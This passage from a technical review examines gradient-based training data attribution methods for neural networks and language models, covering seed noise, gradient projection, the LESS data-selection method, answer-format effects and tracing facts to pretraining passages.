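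| Method | Linear datamodelling score | Correlation between test pieces |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, ten models | 0.318 | 0.022 |
| TracIn | 0.149 | 0.106 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.089 | 0.129 |

Grad-Cos predicts slightly better than Grad-Dot here, the reverse of what Wei and colleagues usually found for further training, but both predict weakly. Some of TRAK's lead may come from averaging over ten models.

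*ARIA* proposes measures like the one in the last column for judging attribution scores without retraining. A method that gives similar scores for every piece can't identify what is specific to one of them. The paper says all four of its diagnostic measures rank the methods in the same order as the linear datamodelling score, but only two do in its results. With four methods, a single measure would match that order by chance one time in 24. The paper also describes the rankings of TracIn and Grad-Dot as largely independent of the test piece, which seems too strong for correlations of 0.11 and 0.13.

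The same measure shows a clearer problem in a larger audio model, which was too expensive to retrain. This model generates sound in three stages. At the middle stage, the correlation was 0.997 for Grad-Cos and 0.991 for TRAK, so each method gave almost the same pattern of scores whatever the model had generated. Normalising the gradients did not prevent this.

### How much changes with the random seed

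The variation between random seeds limits how well any score can predict retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ of an output f into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second part, the variation between seeds, remains even if the method predicts the average output perfectly.

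The effect of removing a single training example is often smaller than the random variation between trained models. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models. The study trained small convolutional networks on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each training example, it compared 50 models trained with the example and 50 trained without it. Each set of 50 consisted of the last five checkpoints from each of ten training runs.

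They then tested whether each example's average effect on each test image differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values. A high p-value means the test can't distinguish the effect from random variation. The Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos columns give the results of the same test on the scores, which also vary from model to model.

| Data and source of variation | Leave-one-out retraining | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
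|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, initial weights | 0.331 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits, order of the data | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initial weights | 0.692 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, order of the data | 0.487 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

On the digits, changing only the order of the data left most effects measurable, but changing the initial weights often hid them. On CIFAR-10, either change alone hid most effects. Nguyen and colleagues found pairs of training and test examples with a consistent effect in several experiments, but such pairs were rare.

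The p-values are only a rough guide. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so the average of 0.692 suggests that this test overstates the noise. Models trained with and without an example started from the same initial weights, which makes their outputs more alike, and the test does not account for this. Directly comparing runs that share initial weights would probably detect more effects.

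Grad-Cos has the lowest p-values, but its scores can be consistent without being accurate. Across digit models with different initial weights, Grad-Cos was consistently different from zero for many pairs whose measured effect was not consistently different from zero. The labels may explain part of this, because they largely determine the sign of the residual cosine and don't change with the seed.

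In these experiments, each example was a relatively large part of the training set. In a set of millions, a typical example is likely to have a much smaller effect. Suppose removing an example raises the test loss by 0.01, and the loss varies between independent runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing the standard error of the estimated effect to half the effect's size would take 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. Removing a large group of important examples can change the loss much more, so noise matters less in tests with groups.

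### What remains when the seed is fixed

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the random variation between runs by fixing the initial weights and data order. They ask how one specific model would have turned out with different training data, rather than how an average model would. Their method, MAGIC, uses the exact derivative through the whole training run.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached a linear datamodelling score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (an approximation of the influence function). When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. They didn't test Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos, and their results aren't directly comparable with those of Deng and colleagues or *ARIA*, which used different tasks and removed half of the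 data.

MAGIC, like Grad-Dot, predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up one number per example. MAGIC's success shows that this method can work very well for small removals, so if Grad-Dot fails on such a task, its individual scores are probably wrong. For larger removals, even predictions from exact derivatives become less accurate, and MAGIC's evaluation score fell as the removed share rose to 20%.

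The exact derivative requires much more access and computation than either simple score. MAGIC requires access to the training procedure, and each test example takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model once. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in the derivative. Some standard training procedures have to change to meet this condition.

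How to interpret a single example's score therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. For a claim about what training on a dataset usually produces, the effect must be large enough to distinguish from the variation between seeds, and averaging over several models helps. For a claim about how a particular model would have turned out without the example, the exact derivative for that training run is much better evidence. Someone with only the final checkpoint can use Grad-Dot to estimate how that checkpoint would respond to a little more training, but a high score doesn't establish that the model would have answered differently if it had never seen the example.

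## What do the scores pick out in language models?

In language models, Grad-Cos gives higher scores to training examples whose answers have the same form as the answer in the test example. When the output is a fact, Grad-Cos finds passages that make the model more likely to produce it, but a simple word search is better at finding passages that state the fact. Grad-Dot does worse at both, largely because a gradient's magnitude depends on the length of the text.

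### Compressing the gradients

One gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 28 GB in 32-bit numbers, so the gradients of 270,000 training examples would fill about 7.6 petabytes. Randomly projecting each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces it to 16 KB and the whole set to 4.4 GB.

Each of the 4,096 numbers is a sum of all the gradient's entries, with a random plus or minus sign in front of each entry. Every gradient gets the same signs. Take the gradients (1, 2) and (3, 1), whose dot product is 5. With two plus signs, the sums are 3 and 4, and their product is 12. With a minus sign in front of the second entry, the sums are −1 and 2, and their product is −2. The average of 12 and −2 is 5. For any two gradients u and v with two entries and signs s₁ and s₂,

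(s₁u₁ + s₂u₂)(s₁v₁ + s₂v₂) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + s₁s₂(u₁v₂ + u₂v₁).

The first two terms on the right are the dot product. The last term is positive as often as negative, so it averages to zero. The same holds for vectors with billions of entries, and averaging over k sums with independent signs brings the result close to the true dot product. For nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error is ‖u‖ ‖v‖ / √k, regardless of the number of parameters.

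This error grows with the gradients' lengths, so it distorts Grad-Dot more than Grad-Cos. Suppose an unrelated passage has a gradient 100 times as long as that of a perfect match. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, the typical error in the unrelated passage's Grad-Dot score is 100/64, or about 1.6, times the score of the perfect match. The typical error in Grad-Cos is 0.016 for both passages, but even that can matter in a large search. Among 365 million unrelated passages with independent errors, the largest error would be about 0.09, or about 0.02 with 65,536 numbers per gradient.

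### A shortcut for linear layers

For a linear layer, the dot product doesn't require the full gradients. As in a classifier's last layer, the gradient for one token (a word or part of a word) is b aᵀ, where a is the layer's input and b the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. The dot product of two tokens' gradients is therefore

(b · b′)(a · a′).

If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

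A text has many tokens, which all pass through the same weights, so its gradient is the sum of b_p a_pᵀ over its tokens p. The dot product of two texts' gradients is then a sum over all pairs of tokens, with p from one text and q from the other:

Σ_p Σ_q (b_p · b′_q)(a_p · a′_q).

Two texts of 45 tokens each have 2,025 token pairs, and comparing them all takes about as many multiplications as comparing the full gradients. Two texts of 2,048 tokens each would take about 34 billion multiplications. The product form is still useful for long texts, because a program can compress a and b with two small random matrices before combining them. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used this method to store 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages. The compressed gradients still took up 87 terabytes.

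### Choosing fine-tuning data with LESS

Grad-Cos can help choose training data as well as explain outputs. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used it to select data for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on instructions paired with good answers. Given a few examples of a skill, their method searches a large pool for training examples that should improve that skill.

The pool contained about 270,000 examples from four collections. The researchers chose data for three benchmarks: MMLU, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; TydiQA, whose answers are short extracts from passages in several languages; and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks that the model answers step by step. LESS works as follows:

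1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and save a checkpoint after each. This step trains only low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product adds a correction to a frozen weight matrix. For Llama-2-7B, the adapters have 135 million parameters, or 2% of the model's total.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that Adam would make for each pool example and project it to 8,192 numbers.
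3. Compute the plain loss gradients of the target examples, project them in the same way and average them within each subtask, such as one MMLU subject.
4. Take the cosine between each pool example's update and each subtask's average gradient. Multiply it by the learning rate and add up the results over the checkpoints.
5. Give each pool example its highest score on any subtask, and select the top 5%.

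The score is a version of TracIn that uses Adam's update on the training side and a cosine instead of the dot product. Computing the pool's gradients took 48 hours on one GPU, but selecting data for a new target then took less than a minute.

Xia and colleagues use the cosine because their dot products favoured short answers. Their loss is an average over the answer's tokens, and averaging cancels part of the variation between tokens. Suppose each token's gradient is a shared part of length 1 plus independent noise of length 10. A one-token answer then has a gradient of length 10, while the average over 100 tokens has length 1.4. If the loss were a sum, the 100-token answer would have the longer gradient, of length 141. Xia and colleagues discuss a similar noise model but doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens of a text are related.

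The table shows what the cosine changed for Llama-2-7B. Lengths are averages in tokens.

| Target | Score, random data | Score, dot product | Score, cosine | Length, random | Length, dot product | Length, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 105 | 11 | 15 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 105 | 20 | 44 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 105 | 19 | 101 |

Data selected with the dot product was worse than random data on two of the three targets. Cosine similarity improved all three scores. It still selected very short examples for MMLU, which suit a test whose answers are single letters.

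Across these targets and three models released in 2023, training on LESS's selection beat training on a random 5% by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It also beat training on the whole pool in five of nine comparisons. Almost all of the gain disappeared without the initial fine-tuning. Selecting data with gradients from the original Llama-2-7B gave an average score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for the full method. Using one checkpoint instead of four gave 47.8.

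### Random selection from large pools

LESS's advantage has not persisted in larger pools. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested LESS and other methods that score data without help from a stronger model. It used one pool of over a million examples from 16 sources and another of more than 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT. Almost none of the methods significantly outperformed random selection.

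*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* concludes that variety matters more than the quality of individual examples when a pool has many sources. LESS scores each example separately, so two copies of a useful example both score high, although the second adds little. The LESS paper lists this among the method's limitations. LESS also aims to select data for a particular skill, whereas *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* looked for data that would improve a model on a wide range of tasks.

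However, random selection is not always best for large pools. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), it outperformed all but two of the methods tested, but RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations, beat it at every size. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, RDS+ scored 50.8, against 50.9 for training on the whole pool. The computation needed for selection was worthwhile only from about that size upwards.

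### Answer format or task

Xia and colleagues believe that LESS finds examples that require the same kind of reasoning as the target. For a Bengali question about a passage, a word search and a comparison of internal representations both selected Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS selected an English question about a passage. But answers to questions about a passage also tend to share a format, a short phrase from the text. The selections don't show whether the gradients reflect the task or the answer format, because the two usually go together in ordinary training data.

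Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied the two separately. They took questions from five benchmarks, on general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code. They then rewrote each benchmark in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

- Judging a statement, with the answers True/False or Yes/No.
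- Choosing among four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- Writing the answer in JSON, a structured data format.

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens and projected it to 16,384 numbers. They left out the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back, because shared vocabulary could make those parts of two gradients similar. The similarity of two datasets is the average Grad-Cos over all 4,096 pairs of examples.

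These averages need a correction before they can be compared, because noisier gradients have lower cosines even when the underlying directions are the same. Kim and colleagues treat each gradient, scaled to length 1, as a direction μ shared by its dataset plus independent noise η:

g = √c μ + √(1 − c) η.

The average cosine between different examples in the same dataset is then c. Between datasets A and B, the expected average is √(c_A c_B) cos(μ_A, μ_B), so dividing by √(c_A c_B) recovers the cosine between the two shared directions. For example, if the average cosine is 0.25 within A, 0.16 within B and 0.08 between them, the corrected cosine is 0.08 / √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.4.

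Averaged over eight models from four families, the corrected cosine was near 0.4 for pairs of datasets from different benchmarks with the same class of format, and near zero for pairs from the same benchmark with different classes. The 280 pairs that shared neither benchmark nor class averaged −0.001, and none exceeded 0.03. Format also mattered more than task at every model size from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining through later fine-tuning.

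This is strong evidence that the shared direction follows the answer format, but weaker evidence of how individual examples rank. The correction removes everything that varies from question to question, including much of the content. If c is 0.25, the shared direction accounts for only a quarter of a gradient's squared length. Format can therefore raise multiple-choice examples in the ranking for a multiple-choice test question, while content determines which of them comes first.

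### The formats that LESS selected

Kim and colleagues also analysed the published LESS selections. They labelled each example's answer format with simple rules, which agreed with manual labels on 27 of 30 examples. Each target's own answer format made up a larger share of its selections than of the pool. The last column is the pool share multiplied by the factor.

| Target | Target's answer format | Share of pool | Factor | Share of selection |
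|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 | 3% |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 | 48% |

These factors would be larger if format alone determined the ranking. The pool contained about 2,400 examples with letter answers, and LESS selected 13,533 examples for MMLU, so it could have included all the letter-answer examples. A factor of 3.7 means that it selected fewer than one in five of them. The preference for short answers was much clearer, since long answers made up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the MMLU selection.

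The factor for BBH depends on the labels. The rules labelled only 6% of the examples in a collection of step-by-step answers as step-by-step. Counting the whole collection as step-by-step lowers the factor to 1.7.

Without the cosine in LESS, short answers would dominate, as the table of lengths shows, because averaging the loss over tokens gives them larger gradients. Kim and colleagues mistakenly describe the cosine as a way to keep long answers from dominating.

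A model that writes a paragraph when a test expects a letter may get no credit, and training on examples with letter answers can fix that. Kim and colleagues accept that format-matched data often improves benchmark scores, and they dispute only the claim that the gradients identify relevant skills. So Grad-Cos can correctly predict that an example will lower the test loss even if the example teaches the model nothing about the subject.

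Their study is also limited to English question answering, with mostly one-word or one-letter answers, and JSON is the only format in its class. The study covers fine-tuning examples and doesn't test how pretraining documents affect what a model writes.

### Passages that state a fact

To study pretraining documents, Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 160-billion-token collection of web text. They tested it on 5,415 facts with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, they searched for the most important texts in two collections, 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and all 365 million passages in C4.

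They checked whether any of the ten highest-scoring texts stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each text separately and measured the average rise in the probability of the correct answer. This second measure is close to what a gradient dot product is meant to predict.

The table compares five methods. BM25 is a standard word search that gives more weight to rare words, and Gecko is a separate model that turns texts into vectors for comparison. TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues propose, corrects the gradients with the optimiser's estimates of their typical size and with an inverse matrix, then takes a cosine. On C4, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos also include the optimiser's correction. The rises are in percentage points.

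| Method | Wikipedia: fact stated in top ten | Wikipedia: rise | C4: fact stated in top ten | C4: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | 0.41 | 85% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 79% | 0.31 | 83% | 0.54 |
| Grad-Dot | 11% | 0.35 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Grad-Cos | 36% | 0.65 | 39% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90 | 52% | 2.11 |

The word search found passages stating the fact far more often than any gradient method did. But on C4, a training step on the passages Grad-Cos selected raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much as a step on the passages from the word search. A step on Wikipedia sentences already marked as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52 points, less than a step on the sentences Grad-Cos selected.

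That comparison doesn't show that the model learned its facts from other passages, because the extra step measures only what a text adds after training, when the model may already encode the fact.

### Why normalisation helped

Dividing by the gradients' norms made the largest difference. Chang and colleagues sum the loss over all tokens in a passage, which gives long passages large gradients, and on C4 Grad-Dot often selected long, irrelevant passages.

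But the same division should make it harder to find the texts with the largest effect, because it ignores how far a training step on each text moves the parameters. Chang and colleagues found their result surprising and suggest that the division removes noise. This is plausible because projection error grows with gradient length, so a few very long gradients can reach the top of the ranking by chance. The first-order prediction is also least reliable for long training gradients that are nearly perpendicular to the test gradient, and many of the highest dot products in a search through millions of texts may come from such cases.

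Chang and colleagues' results differ from those of Wei and colleagues, who found that Grad-Dot usually predicted the effects of further training better than Grad-Cos. Wei and colleagues measured agreement on a sample of training examples, most of them from small tabular datasets. Chang and colleagues tested only the top ten results of a very large search, where a few badly overestimated scores are enough to spoil the list.

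TRAK, too, did worse when it had more sentences to search. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first sentence that states the fact) was 0.401 with 300 candidate sentences per fact, and 0.001 with all 19.6 million.

### What the influential passages contain

Before Chang and colleagues adjusted TrackStar's inverse matrix, many different prompts retrieved the same texts, which mostly resembled the prompts in wording. They therefore estimated the matrix partly from the test prompts' gradients, so that it gives less weight to directions the prompts share. On Wikipedia, this raised the share of facts with a correct sentence in the top ten from 41% to 50%. Surface form can thus affect attribution to pretraining text as well as to fine-tuning examples, although this experiment, unlike Kim and colleagues', doesn't separate form from task.

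For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. Another 40% included at least part of a name from the fact. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the highest-ranked passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on associations between names and places when it hasn't learned about the person. In another case, the prompt asked for a man's native language, and the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam, which supports the guess that he spoke Dutch but doesn't confirm it.

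Other results were noise. For the prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and games. One highly ranked passage for the answer "English" repeated a website notice that an entry was available only in certain languages. This happens partly because the score is a sum over token pairs, so many repetitions of a weakly related phrase can add up to a high score.

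The method can also help explain apparent mistakes. The model's answer didn't match the reference answer for 1,592 of the facts. For 28.5% of these, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, and many of those answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the reference answer was "comedian".

The passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model was trained on more text. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on passages that state a fact. The gap was still large for the 8-billion-parameter model.

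### How far the methods agree

If a word search and a gradient score select different texts, one can't simply replace the other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods directly, without testing which was right. The methods use four sources of information:

- Loss gradients: Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos, a version with Adam's correction and an approximate influence function.
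- The model's internal states: two versions of its final-layer activations and a summary of its attention patterns.
- Vectors from two separate text-embedding models.
- Shared words: BM25 and two other measures of overlap.

They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, covering mathematics, code, reading comprehension, facts and general instructions. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents.

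One measure was the rank correlation between two methods' scores for all documents on the same test example. Another was how accurately one method's scores predicted which of two random documents the other method would rank higher, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that use the same source of information. Between methods that use different sources, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with text embeddings. The rank correlation between gradient scores and text embeddings was negligible.

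Schoenegger and Roth report a more puzzling result for the influence function. Its rank correlation with the gradient similarity scores was negligible, but the pairwise predictions were accurate. They conclude that a low average rank correlation doesn't prevent one method from replacing another. However, they fitted the predictor separately for each test example and allowed it to reverse the order of the scores. The predictor could therefore be right every time even if the two methods ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders.

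Kendall rank correlation is the share of pairs that the two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so an accuracy of 75% for a single test example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. Accuracy can therefore be high while the average correlation is near zero, if the methods agree for some test examples and reverse each other's order for others. Replacing the influence function with a score that takes less compute would then require knowing, for each test example, whether to reverse the ranking.

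Schoenegger and Roth also suggest that agreement on pairs of documents may explain why methods that use different sources of information have done similarly well in earlier tests. Their results give this only limited support, since most accuracies between sources were below 65%.

One comparison covered the five closest documents under four methods, using the examples where two methods agreed most and least. In mathematics and code, documents with similar gradients often shared a structure. For one coding problem, the answers in all five documents contained only a block of code, and at most one document was relevant to the problem. In the general instructions, refusals of unsafe requests appeared alongside statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date.

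These similarities are broader than the formats that Kim and colleagues varied, because refusing a request is a behaviour as well as a way of wording a response. BM25, which scores word overlap, found a different kind of surface match. It often selected documents that shared a standard instruction or a description of an imaginary user, even when their tasks were otherwise unrelated.
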